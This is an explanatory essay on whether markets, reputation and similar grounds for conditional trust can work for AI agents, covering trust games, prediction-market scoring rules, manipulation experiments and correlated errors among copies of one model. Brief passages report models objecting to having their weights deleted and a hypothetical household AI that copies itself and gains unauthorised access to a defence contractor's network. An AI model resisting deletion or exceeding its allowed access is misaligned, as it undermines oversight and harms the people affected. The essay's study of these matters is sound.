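# Markets, reputation, courts and peer review as grounds for trust, and whether they can work for AI agents

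## What conditional trust requires, and what an AI agent is

Conditional trust is reliance on another party because, and only as long as, evidence or incentives make good conduct likely. Most dealings between strangers depend on it. A shopper pays a seller in another country, and a doctor prescribes a drug based on trials that other people ran. Four institutions supply much of that evidence and many of those incentives. Markets combine what many traders know into a price. Reputation gives people a reason to behave well, because a bad record drives away future business. Courts give less weight to witnesses who would gain from being believed. In peer review, other specialists assess a claim before it is published.

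All four institutions developed among humans, and AI agents have now begun to take part in them. An AI agent is a language model combined with instructions, memory and tools, which takes actions towards a goal, such as placing an order, writing a report or checking another agent's work. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and could have to answer for it. An operator can copy an agent, alter it, discard it and restart it under a new name, and many agents may share one underlying model. Whether the four institutions can work for AI agents depends on what conditional trust requires and on what exactly a person relies on when relying on an agent.

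### The decision to trust

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay of the early 1980s, treated trust as a bet. A truster puts something of value at a trustee's disposal before knowing what the trustee will do with it. In one of Coleman's examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, late on a Friday afternoon. He needed £200,000 within half an hour because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release a ship without cash. The manager arranged the payment in minutes, with no contract. He knew how much the bank could lose. The possible gain, future business from the shipowner, was less definite, and the chance of repayment was the main unknown.

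Write *p* for the chance that the trustee behaves well, *G* for what the truster gains in that case and *L* for what the truster loses otherwise. Relying on the trustee pays, on average, when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Suppose a truster gains 10 from a deal if the trustee keeps its word and loses 90 if it cheats. The deal is worth taking only if the chance that the trustee keeps its word is above 90%. At exactly 90%, the truster gains nothing on average, because nine honest trustees bring in 10 each and the tenth cheats and causes a loss of 90. If a third party promises to cover 80 of that loss, the truster stands to lose only 10, and the deal is worth taking at any chance above 50%. The trustee is no more honest than before, but the truster needs much less confidence in its honesty.

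A small laboratory game shows why the chance that a trustee will honor trust can be low. Werner Raub, another sociologist, described one version in a farewell lecture published by Utrecht University (2017). The truster has 20 points and can keep them or hand them over. If the truster hands them over, the experimenter triples them, and the trustee either splits the 60 evenly or keeps them all. The truster could gain 10 points or lose 20, so trusting is worthwhile only if the chance of an even split is above two-thirds. But a trustee who cares only about points will keep all 60. The truster can foresee this and so keeps the 20, which leaves both with less than they would have had from an even split.

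The rule is a simplification. Coleman stated it for a truster with no aversion to risk, and people also mind being betrayed, apart from the money they lose. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, raised the more practical objection that Coleman's truster can only trust or walk away, whereas a real one can also insure, sue or keep watch, so on this view the opposite of trusting someone is checking up on them.

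Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, turned this into a definition of trust as reduced monitoring and simulated it. Checking whether a partner cooperated slightly reduces a player's payoff. A player using the trust strategy checks every round until its partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a fixed margin. It then checks only occasionally, but returns to checking every round if it catches a defection. This strategy helped cooperation most where the temptation to cheat was large. The simulations also included the counter-strategy of cooperating until the partner checks less often and then cheating.

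The same measure works on language models. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports a game in which agents with limited budgets decide how often to verify a teammate. The agent that came to trust fastest, and then stuck to its decisions, won every adverse scenario, while the agent that never came to trust lost them all. The game's penalty for indecision caused 99% of the latter agent's deaths. A milder penalty might have changed that ranking, though constant checking would still have used some of the budget.

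### Three ways an institution can help

An institution can affect the decision to trust in three ways. It can inform the truster, which improves the estimate of *p* without changing the trustee's conduct. It can reduce what the trustee gains from cheating, which raises *p* itself. Or it can limit the truster's loss, which lowers the minimum *p* at which trust is justified.

In the Hambros deal, the Amsterdam bank that paid the shipyard relied on Hambros, which owed it the £200,000 whatever the shipowner did. Coleman calls this kind of intermediary a guarantor. An adviser only vouches for the trustee, and risks only a reputation for good judgment.

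Limiting the truster's loss can conflict with improving the trustee's conduct. Bohnet, Herrmann and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Outcomes in the Trust Game*, gave people in Oman, the United States and Vietnam a choice between the two. If the truster walked away, both sides got 10 points. If the truster went ahead, an honest trustee left both sides with 15, while a cheat took 25 and left the truster 5. Before playing, the truster could add 5 points to any one payoff. Trusters could insure themselves by adding the points to their own payoff after a betrayal, which eliminated the loss. They could also offer a bonus by adding the points to the trustee's payoff for honesty, which cut the profit from cheating from 10 to 5.

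About two-thirds of the trusters took the insurance. Those who offered the bonus instead were treated honestly three times as often, but still only about half the time, and on average they would have earned more with insurance. They may have been too optimistic, or they may have been willing to pay for a better chance of avoiding betrayal, a motive the bare decision rule leaves out.

A deposit can both deter abuse and compensate the truster. Raub (2004) modelled a trustee who pledges something of value and loses it on abusing trust. In the 20-point game, keeping everything earns the trustee 30 points more than splitting, so a pledge worth more than 30 points makes splitting the better choice. If the lost pledge goes to the truster, it also compensates them. Willingness to make the pledge is also a sign to the truster of good intentions.

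The three effects need not occur together. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives the example of an employer who pays for a new employee's training. If the employee signs a contract to repay part of the cost on leaving early, the contract both binds the employee and compensates the employer. An employee who buys a house near the office also makes leaving expensive, and signals that they have no outside offer in view, but the employer gets nothing if they leave anyway. A pledge of this kind can work even if the parties never deal with each other again.

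The four institutions mix these kinds of help in different proportions:

- Markets inform, through prices that pool what many traders know, and they make a careless or false judgment cost the trader money.
- Reputation informs the truster about past dealings and makes cheating cost future business.
- Courts limit the loss through damages and make cheating dearer through penalties, though they must first work out whose testimony to believe.
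- Peer review informs readers by having specialists test a claim, and offers them little if the claim later proves false.

### Trust in persons and trust in systems

In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes two kinds of trust. Interpersonal trust is general reliance on someone whose character one knows, and it rests on morals and reputation. Social trust is confidence that a stranger will behave predictably, and it rests on laws and security technology. A person can ask a friend to take a parcel across town or pay the post office to do it. Either will get it there, but only the post office's method can grow into a worldwide delivery network. In a 2023 talk of the same title, Schneier added that a passenger relies on the airline more than on the particular pilot, and a diner relies on health codes more than on the cook.

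Schneier worries that people will confuse the two kinds of trust when they deal with AI. A system that talks like a friend invites interpersonal trust, but it is a service that a company runs for its own ends. He proposes laws that regulate the companies, because he holds that a human is always responsible for what an AI does.

Reputation fits this division awkwardly. Schneier classes it with relations between people, but his own example of social trust is the ride-hailing company Uber, where driver and passenger both compete for star ratings. A rating that thousands of strangers can read is closer to a security technology than to personal acquaintance. This impersonal form is the one that matters for dealings with AI agents, and it has to apply to something identifiable. A health code applies to a restaurant, which has an address and an owner. It is less obvious what a rating, a rule or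 a deposit would apply to in the case of an AI agent, because an agent is an assembly of parts.

### The parts of an AI agent

| Part | What it is | A change that can leave the other parts in place |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, fixed in training, that turn input into output | The operator switches to a newer or cheaper model |
| Running copy | One execution of the model on some hardware | The copy stops, or a hundred more start |
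| Instructions | Text that sets the agent's role, rules and task | The operator rewrites them between two jobs |
| Memory | Stored notes and records from earlier sessions | Someone erases it, edits it or gives it to another agent |
| Tools | The programs and permissions through which the agent acts | The agent gains the power to make payments |
| Account | The name, key or login that others see | The operator moves the agent to a new one |
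| Operator | The person or organisation that runs the agent | The business changes hands |

Designers already build agents from separable parts. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models. Everything particular to Ada, including eleven written values and the records of past sessions, is stored as text that software includes in each call to the model. None of it is in the model's weights, so the design does not depend on that particular model. *SemaClaw* (2026) presents a system that stores an agent's persona, accumulated memory and current workspace separately, and can switch the workspace mid-session while keeping the persona.

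Such a change may alter how the agent behaves. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to a simulated world of fifty others, then transplanted memories between agents. Ordinary agents that received the authoritarian's memories moved part of the way towards its behaviour, and the authoritarian persona moved part of the way towards theirs when given an ordinary agent's memories. Changing the model also shifted behaviour. No single part determined all of an agent's behaviour, but the experiment could not fully separate the effects of persona and memory, because each persona had written the memories it passed on.

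The running copy is a poor guide to what counts as one AI agent, though it might look like the nearest thing to a body. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that even a single conversation can jump between chips in different parts of the world. The paper imagines a household in 2030 whose AI starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, federal agents come to the door about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains, and the question has no obvious answer.

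The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the partner in a conversation is a virtual entity tied to a thread of memory, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, compares this to the shopping cart on a retail site, which is still one cart to the shopper even though machines around the world implement it. This view is reasonable for a chat, but less useful to a stranger deciding whether to do business with an agent. The stranger usually sees an account but not the memory behind it, and cannot tell whether someone has copied or edited that memory.

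Asking an agent what it is won't settle the question either, because its answer depends on training. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained some versions of five models to identify with their weights, and others to identify with the weights together with tools, access and memory. In four of the five models, the versions with the broader identity objected less often to having the weights deleted.

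### Three senses of "the same agent"

A householder who recognises a courier's face can infer that the courier is the same person who came before, would have to answer for a lost parcel, and is likely to be as careful as last time. For an AI agent, these are three separate questions: whether the account is the same, whether the operator is the same, and whether the pattern of behaviour is the same.

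Suppose an agent keeps the books for small shops. Its operator might replace the model with a cheaper one, which could change the quality of the work even though the account and operator stay the same. The operator might later sell the account, with its excellent ratings, to a stranger. The shops would then see the same name and perhaps the same work, but a different party would be responsible if something went wrong. Alternatively, if complaints piled up, the operator could move the same model, instructions and memory to a new account, leaving only the record behind. Meanwhile, a rival firm may run the same model with nearly the same instructions, in which case two agents with different accounts and operators would behave alike.

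Each question needs different evidence. A login or a cryptographic key can show that the account is the same. Linking that account to an operator requires something like a contract or a registration. Arbel and colleagues call this link "thin" identity, and use "thick" identity for what distinguishes one AI actor from another. Showing that an agent still behaves the same way takes repeated testing. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines an agent's identity by the attributes that persist across its outputs, and allows an attribute to change if the new one belongs to the same class. Such a test can show that an agent still works as it did last month, but not who is legally responsible for it.

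All of this has partial precedents, such as firms selling brands and people writing under pseudonyms. But a human who changes names keeps the same memories, habits and legal liabilities, and cannot be in two places at once.

### Two facts about people

Markets, reputation, courts and peer review often assume two things about their participants. The first is that they persist over time. Raub distinguishes learning, which draws on past dealings, from control, which works through the prospect of future ones. Learning requires that the party acting now is the one that built up the record, and control requires that the same party will still be there to bear the consequences. *Synergy* (2026), a design for agents on an open network, treats lasting identity as a structural requirement because without it "every interaction starts from zero".

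The other fact is that participants are separate minds, whose errors are partly independent. They are not fully independent because people copy one another. Coleman recalled the sociology department at Columbia University in the early 1950s, where a graduate student's standing among the faculty would rise mysteriously and then collapse. The professors had little contact with students and relied on each other's opinions. One would adopt a colleague's good opinion of a student, and the colleague would then take this as independent confirmation. The student's standing collapsed when somebody finally saw the student's work.

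Additional reviewers catch more flaws when their errors are independent. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in 2.7% of cases. If they always fail on the same papers, all three miss it in 30% of cases, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. Error correlation is the degree to which participants are wrong on the same questions. Human reviewers, with different training and experience, fall somewhere between those extremes. The error correlation of agents built on one model has to be measured, since different names and instructions do not make their errors independent.

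## How market prices combine scattered information

A market can draw on what thousands of strangers know without anyone finding out who they are. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made this a main argument for leaving economic decisions to prices. He wrote that experts can collect scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which steamer is half-empty or which machine is idle. Such facts change daily and lose most of their detail when turned into statistics, so a central planner could not gather them in time to use them.

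People on the spot know their own circumstances but not what is happening elsewhere. Hayek argued that prices give them enough information to get by. If a source of tin fails or somebody finds a new use for the metal, tin becomes more expensive and its users economise on it. Some switch to substitutes, which makes those more expensive too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone knows what started it. Hayek marvelled that this works among tens of thousands of people "whose identity could not be ascertained by months of investigation".

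A prediction market applies Hayek's idea about the use of resources to a question of fact. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents amounts to an estimate that the event has a 60% chance of happening.

### From a trade to an inference

In a market on whether a factory will open by June, a share might trade at 60 cents. An electrician on the site knows the wiring is late and puts the chance at 30%. The electrician therefore values a share at only 30 cents and sells, and the price falls. The other traders know nothing about the wiring, but they see the fall and conclude that somebody probably has bad news. A supplier who already doubted that the machines would arrive on time may now sell too. Trading stops when nobody expects to gain by moving the price further.

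Traders can also learn from offers that nobody makes. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2020) works through an example from a laboratory market. An asset is worth 50, 240 or 490, with equal probability. Half the traders privately learn one of the two wrong values, and the other half learn the other. Suppose the asset is worth 50. Traders who know that it is not worth 240 value it at 270, the average of 50 and 490. Traders who know that it is not worth 490 value it at 145. Anyone who had ruled out 50 would pay up to 365. When nobody offers more than 270, a careful trader can work out that nobody has ruled out 50, so 50 must be the true value. The price should then drop to 50, far below either group's own estimate.

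This takes more than honest trading. Each trader has to think about what the others would have done if they had known something different.

### Who pays for the information

The electrician learned about the wiring for free, but traders often have to pay for what they know. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that this limits how much information a price can contain. If the price contained everything that informed traders knew, anyone could get that information from the price for free, so nobody would pay for research. But then the price would contain no information, and a single trader who did some research could make a good profit, so that situation couldn't last either.

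In their model, one part of an asset's return is open to any trader who pays a fixed cost, and another part is unknowable. The supply of the asset also varies at random. A trader who sees a high price therefore cannot tell whether good news or short supply caused it, and this noise lets the informed traders profit from what they know. People go on buying information until the advantage just covers the cost. If some traders but not all of them end up informed, then

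$$1-\rho^2 = \frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n}.$$

Here *ρ*² is the share of the variation in the knowable part that the price reveals, *c* is the cost of the information and *a* is the traders' risk aversion. The quality of the information, *n*, is the variance of the knowable part divided by the variance of the unknowable part. With *ac* = 0.05 and *n* = 1, the price reveals about 89% of what the informed traders know, or 78% if the cost doubles.

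The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. More noise makes being informed more profitable, so more traders pay for information, and in this model their trading exactly offsets the information lost to the noise.

Informed traders can make money only if someone else loses it. In a stock market, those losses can fall on people who trade for other reasons, such as raising cash or spreading risk. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) that a market set up purely to collect information may not attract such people. Rational traders should then be wary of anyone who wants to bet with them, because one side's gain is the other's loss. In a small market, it's also possible that only one person knows anything about a question, and if everyone else is aware of that, nobody will bet with that person.

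### A market maker that pays for what traders know

Hanson's solution was an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade and whose losses a patron covers. The patron is in effect buying information. The most widely studied version is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, analysed in detail. Let *q*ᵢ be the number of shares in outcome *i* that traders have bought so far. The program keeps track of a cost function and derives each price from it:

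$$C(q) = b\log\sum_i e^{q_i/b}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}.$$

A trader whose purchase changes the totals from *q* to *q*′ pays *C*(*q*′) − *C*(*q*). The patron chooses *b*. With a larger *b*, moving the price takes more money, and the patron can lose more.

Suppose *b* = 100 and there are two outcomes, yes and no. Before anyone trades, both prices are 0.5. To raise the price of yes to 0.8, a trader must buy 100 log 4 = 138.6 shares. They cost 100 log 5 − 100 log 2 = 91.6, or about 66 cents each, because the price rises as the trader buys. If the answer is yes, the shares pay 138.6 and the trader makes 47.0. If it is no, the trader loses the 91.6.

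Whether this is a good trade depends on what the trader believes. Someone who thinks that yes has an 80% chance expects to collect 0.8 × 138.6 = 110.9, and so to gain 19.3. A manipulator who believes that the chance is really 50%, but wants other people to see a price of 0.8, expects to collect only 69.3 and so to lose 22.3. In general, a trader who believes *π* and moves the price from *p* to *r* expects to gain

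$$b\left[\pi\log\frac{r}{p} + (1-\pi)\log\frac{1-r}{1-p}\right].$$

The expected gain is largest when *r* equals *π*, so a trader who thinks only about the current trade does best by moving the price to exactly the probability he or she believes. If the trader who believes 80% moves the price too far, to 0.9, the expected gain falls from 19.3 to 14.8.

If prices start even, the patron can lose at most 100 log 2 = 69.3, however many people trade. The patron also does not have to trust the traders. Whoever buys the 138.6 shares pays 91.6 in advance, which is the most that person can lose, so the patron has no debt to collect and does not need to know the buyer's name or past conduct.

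### One trader behind many accounts

In an opinion poll, someone who answers ten times under ten names counts ten times. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent participants. Under Hanson's rule, splitting trades across accounts earns nothing extra. Suppose the trader in the example uses one account to move the price from 0.5 to 0.6 and another to move it from 0.6 to 0.8. The trader buys 40.5 shares for 22.3 with the first account and 98.1 shares for 69.3 with the second. The total is 138.6 shares for 91.6, the same as with a single account.

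The reason is that the payments telescope. If the trades take the market from *q*⁰ through *q*¹ to *q*², their total cost is

$$[C(q^1)-C(q^0)] + [C(q^2)-C(q^1)] = C(q^2)-C(q^0).$$

The middle term cancels, as all the middle terms would with a thousand steps, so only the start and end points matter. Buying with one account and selling back with another also gains nothing. An operator running a hundred copies of an AI agent would pay the same as an operator running one. This result applies only to the rule itself. A platform could easily undo it, for instance by giving every new account free money to bet with.

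Traders can still profit from bluffing under this rule. Suppose the trader who believes the probability is 80% first pushes the price down to 0.4. Others mistake this for bad news and push the price down further to 0.3, and the trader then buys until it reaches 0.8. The trader's two moves have a combined expected gain of 39.2, about twice the expected gain from honest trading. Traders who suspect bluffing would be slower to follow others' trades, but they would then also learn less from honest ones.

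### When trading has to reveal the truth

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, studied markets with only a few traders, each of whom has part of the relevant information and may bluff. He proved that whether the price still ends up right depends on which outcomes the shares pay out on.

A standard example from his paper can be restated with coins. Two people each toss a fair coin and look at it without showing the other. A share pays $1 if the coins match. Whatever they see, each still puts the chance of a match at 50%, so if the price is 50 cents, neither has a reason to trade. The price stays there forever, even though their combined information would show whether the coins match.

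Now suppose the share pays $1 only if both coins are heads, and the price starts at 25 cents. A person who sees tails knows that the share is worthless and sells. A person who sees heads thinks it is worth 50 cents and buys. Either trade shows how the coin that person saw landed.

Ostrovsky calls a security, meaning any tradable claim, separable if the first kind of deadlock is impossible. Formally, a security *X* is non-separable if there are some prior beliefs *P* and some value *v* such that

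$$E_P[X \mid \Pi_i(\omega)] = v$$

for every trader *i* and every state of the world *ω* that *P* allows, while *X* differs from *v* in at least one of those states. Here Π*ᵢ*(*ω*) is what trader *i* learns in state *ω*. In the plainer wording of *Designing Informative Securities* (2012), separability means that traders agree on a value only when it reflects their pooled information.

If a security is separable, its price converges in every equilibrium to the value that the pooled information implies, even if traders bluff. The argument uses a hypothetical outsider who watches the prices and knows the traders' strategies. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the value was still in doubt, separability would guarantee that some trader could expect a profit from moving the price, and that this profit would not shrink to nothing in later rounds. A profit-maximising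 trader would not keep passing it up, so in equilibrium the outsider's beliefs cannot settle until the value is no longer in doubt.

For a non-separable security, the theorem shows only that the price can stay wrong under some set of prior beliefs. In the matching game, the deadlock occurs only if both coins are fair. If one of them lands heads 60% of the time, the person who sees the other coin has a reason to trade, and that trade reveals how the other coin landed. The market's organiser could also break the deadlock by opening a second market on whether the first coin is heads.

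The theorem assumes that traders start from the same prior beliefs and draw every correct inference. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that prices can fail to aggregate information even for separable securities when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that kind of uncertainty. The initial price, which should not matter, then affects how much information trading reveals. Their experiment with prediction markets confirmed both effects. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) found that a small change in traders' private information can make a separable security non-separable, and studied markets where traders can acquire further signals as a remedy. Another remedy is checkable evidence, such as the players in the coin game showing each other their coins. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that prices aggregate information for any security, separable or not,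 if what traders can verify meets certain conditions.

Even a perfect market only pools its traders' beliefs, so it cannot remove an error they all share. This is a particular concern if the traders are AI agents built on the same model.

### How well people do it

Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder ran the classic laboratory test in 1988, using hints like those in the example with values of 50, 240 and 490. As Corgnet and colleagues describe it, the test had three designs. In the first, traders dealt in a single asset worth different amounts to different people, and prices did not reflect the pooled information. Prices came close to the true value in the second design, which had a separate asset for each of the three possible outcomes, and in the third, which had a single asset worth the same to everyone. Many later authors cited the experiment as proof that markets aggregate information.

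Corgnet and colleagues repeated the two successful designs with 144 students, collecting four times as much data as the original study, and neither worked. They then combined the two designs' features, a separate asset for each outcome and assets worth the same to every trader, and prices did reflect the pooled information. Most real prediction markets have both features, so the failed replication casts less doubt on them, but it does suggest that the details of a market's design matter a great deal.

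*How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?* (Page and Siemroth, 2021) gives a broader estimate, finding that prices in experimental markets contained almost all of the traders' public information but less than half of their private information. The estimate covers 664 markets from five studies, according to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026). Stock markets may do no better. *How well do financial prices aggregate dispersed information?* (Bond, 2025) estimates from the behaviour of prices and dividends that a single representative investor knows much more than the price conveys.

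This seems hard to reconcile with the good forecasting record of prediction markets. Hanson's 2003 paper reports that the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange, came closer to US presidential election results than the major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight, even though the official forecasters had seen the market prices. More recently, Diercks and colleagues (2026), cited by Galanis, found that prices on Kalshi, one of the largest commercial exchanges, predicted US inflation and growth figures at least as well as professional forecasters did.

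But a market can beat a poll without using everything its traders know, as long as it uses more than the poll does. A few traders may supply most of this information. Galanis also cites a study by Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) of real prediction markets that used Hanson's rule. Informed traders were a small minority, and only they earned the profits that the rule should pay for information. Markets that included them forecast better than those without them.

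### Can someone push the price?

The manipulator in the worked example expected to lose 22.3, and that money goes to anyone who trades the other way. Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can therefore make a market's price more accurate on average. In their model, other traders know that someone may be manipulating the price but are unsure in which direction. The chance to win the manipulator's money gives them more reason to pay for research. Similarly, in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, more noise leads traders to gather more information.

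For this to work, somebody has to notice the wrong price and find it worth correcting. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether people do. They used Manifold, a platform where people trade in a play currency that could at the time be converted into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, in each of 817 markets, they randomly pushed the price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5 points or left it alone, and then tracked it.

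| Time after the trade | Average gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect remained after two months. In an earlier experiment with random bets on racehorses, the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes, but regular racegoers probably had a much firmer idea of what the odds should be. Real money did not obviously help remove the effect. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test with 4-point shocks in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. Their trades cost $15.72 on average, and the effects again faded but did not disappear in the six days for which they had data on every market.

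After a week, markets with an above-average number of traders had undone 33% of the shock, compared with 17% in the others. The figure was 47% for markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, and 23% for the rest, though so few markets had a Metaculus counterpart that the difference could be due to chance. The difference does fit Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation, which is that traders treat the price as evidence and rely on it less when they have another estimate. Learning from the price spreads the electrician's knowledge through a market, but it can also make a false price persist. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who ignored the price eventually undid about 40% of a shock, while traders who adopted the price as their own belief undid none of it.

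The experiment does not refute Hanson and Oprea, because it did not test whether regular manipulation would eventually draw in better-informed traders and improve accuracy. It measured how long single, unannounced shocks lasted, mostly in small markets with an average of 27 traders. Small shocks are also the hardest case for Hanson and Oprea's argument, because they leave other traders little to win and so little reason to do research. Under Hanson's rule with *b* = 100, a manipulator who believes the probability is 50% and moves the price to 0.55 expects to lose only 0.5, less than a fortieth of the expected loss from moving it to 0.8.

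Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, because they made only one trade in each market, and a real manipulator could trade repeatedly, in different sizes. A manipulator could also use many accounts. Under Hanson's rule, this is no cheaper than using one, but it may be more persuasive. Other traders could mistake ten small purchases from ten accounts for the independent judgments of ten people, much as Coleman's Columbia professors took their own opinion, repeated back to them, for independent confirmation.

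## Markets in which AI agents trade

AI agents already trade in markets that people set up for one another. Kalshi and other prediction markets admit automated traders, and in May 2026 the US broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts. Markets can work when traders are anonymous, but they depend on how those traders behave. Prices pool private information only if traders can infer what others know from those others' trades. Mistakes cancel out only if traders make different ones, and competition keeps prices low only if sellers act independently. Researchers have tested language models on all three conditions.

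### Learning from other agents' trades

Galanis tested whether AI agents can infer private information from a change in price, as the other traders did when the electrician sold. Each market had three traders with £1,000 each, who took turns trading under Hanson's scoring rule. They bet on whether a company's profits would exceed a million, which depended on three facts, A, B and C, each equally likely to be a yes or a no. Every trader privately knew some of the facts, and together they knew all of them. The securities were all separable in Ostrovsky's sense, so fully rational traders would always have brought the price to the security's true value.

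There were four levels of difficulty. In the easy version, each trader knew one of three yes-or-no facts, and the answer was yes if at least two of them were yes. All three were. The first trader, knowing only that A was yes, should have put the chance at 75% and moved the price to 0.75. The second trader, knowing that B was yes, could tell from that price that A was too, so the answer had to be yes.

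In the medium and hard versions, the answer was yes only if facts A, B and C were all yes. In the medium version C was no, so the third trader, who knew C, could tell the answer without looking at the price. In the hard version all three were yes, so the third trader had to infer A and B from the earlier trades.

The very hard version is a form of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. Each trader knew two facts and lacked the third, and the answer was yes only if exactly two facts were. Again all three were, so the right price was 0. The reasoning goes like this:

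1. The first trader sees that B and C are yes but does not know A, and so sets the price at 0.5. The others can conclude that B and C are not both no, because the first trader would then have known that the answer was no.
2. The second trader sees that A and C are yes but does not know B, and leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been a no, B would have had to be a yes, and the second trader would have known the answer and moved the price. So C must be a yes.
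3. The third trader sees that A and B are yes, concludes that all three are, and sells until the price is close to 0.

The third trader has to learn something from the fact that the second trader did not move the price.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026, using eight models that ranged from small open ones to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Another 576 markets in April used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. The last two columns of the table give the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the truth.

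| Version | Median probability on the true answer, all first-wave teams | Near the truth, four strongest first-wave teams | Near the truth, April models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Almost 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | Almost 1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 0.5 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the very hard version, the median market was no better than a coin toss. Stronger models did not help, though they failed differently. About 30% of first-wave markets in this version ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer, compared with 10% of the April markets. Two-thirds of the April markets ended near 0.5, a price that is less likely to mislead anyone but contains no information. People have similar trouble, and in the laboratory studies that Galanis cites, most manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Models released since April may do better.

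Galanis let some agents post public comments, told some to maximise their profit over the whole market instead of the current round, and gave some agents extra rounds to trade in. None of these changes made a measurable difference. In theory, they don't matter to fully rational traders, whose prices reach the truth anyway. These agents' prices often did not, so the theory can't explain why the changes had no measurable effect.

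One likely reason is that the agents used the comments badly. Their public comments averaged 40 words, against 84 for their private notes, and they often withheld what they knew. They also showed little sign of planning. An agent loses nothing by revealing its information after its last trade, but the agents did not reveal more then. They revealed most in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which a market could end, even when they knew that it would run for nine. The finding on comments is fairly firm, because the experiment could have detected quite a small average effect. The experiment rules out only large effects from the instruction to think ahead.

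Agents pooled information even when they were copies of one model. Three of the four April teams consisted of three identical models, yet every market in the medium version ended near the truth. Each copy had a fact that the others lacked, and its trades could reveal that fact just as a different model's trades could.

### Copies with the same blind spot

When all the copies of a model work from the same knowledge, a market of them may be no more accurate than one copy alone. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, bet on two-answer questions from TruthfulQA, a test that targets popular misconceptions. Each copy started with $100 and carried its gains and losses through 50 questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. The market was right about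 68% of the time, compared with 70% for one copy answering alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows why the other nine copies added so little. Suppose each of *N* traders makes an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two traders have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{1}{N^2}\left[N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

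The square brackets contain one variance for each trader and two covariances for each pair. If the traders were independent, the average error of *N*eff of them would have variance *σ*²/*N*eff. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Ten traders with a correlation of 0.70 count as only 10/7.3, or about 1.4, uncorrelated traders. Adding copies shrinks only the term (1 − *ρ*)/*N*, not *ρ*, so the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 1.43 here. Forty copies count as 1.41 and a thousand as 1.43. In the experiment, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether there were five copies or forty.

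*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two sources of error in small models' rough numerical estimates. Repeated estimates from one model scattered independently around that model's average answer to a question, so averaging removed the scatter. But the average answer was itself wrong by some amount, which no number of repetitions could correct.

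The formula assumes that errors are equally correlated between every pair of traders. It describes the spread of their average error, which is not the same as the accuracy of a market where traders bet different amounts. Errors also correlate whenever some questions are harder than others. TruthfulQA may increase this correlation because its questions are meant to catch mistakes that are common in the text models learn from.

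Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that human or automated raters prefer. They compared versions of the same model before and after this step. In Tulu 3, an open model family from the research institute AllenAI, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger version's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so its copies made fewer errors but shared more of them.

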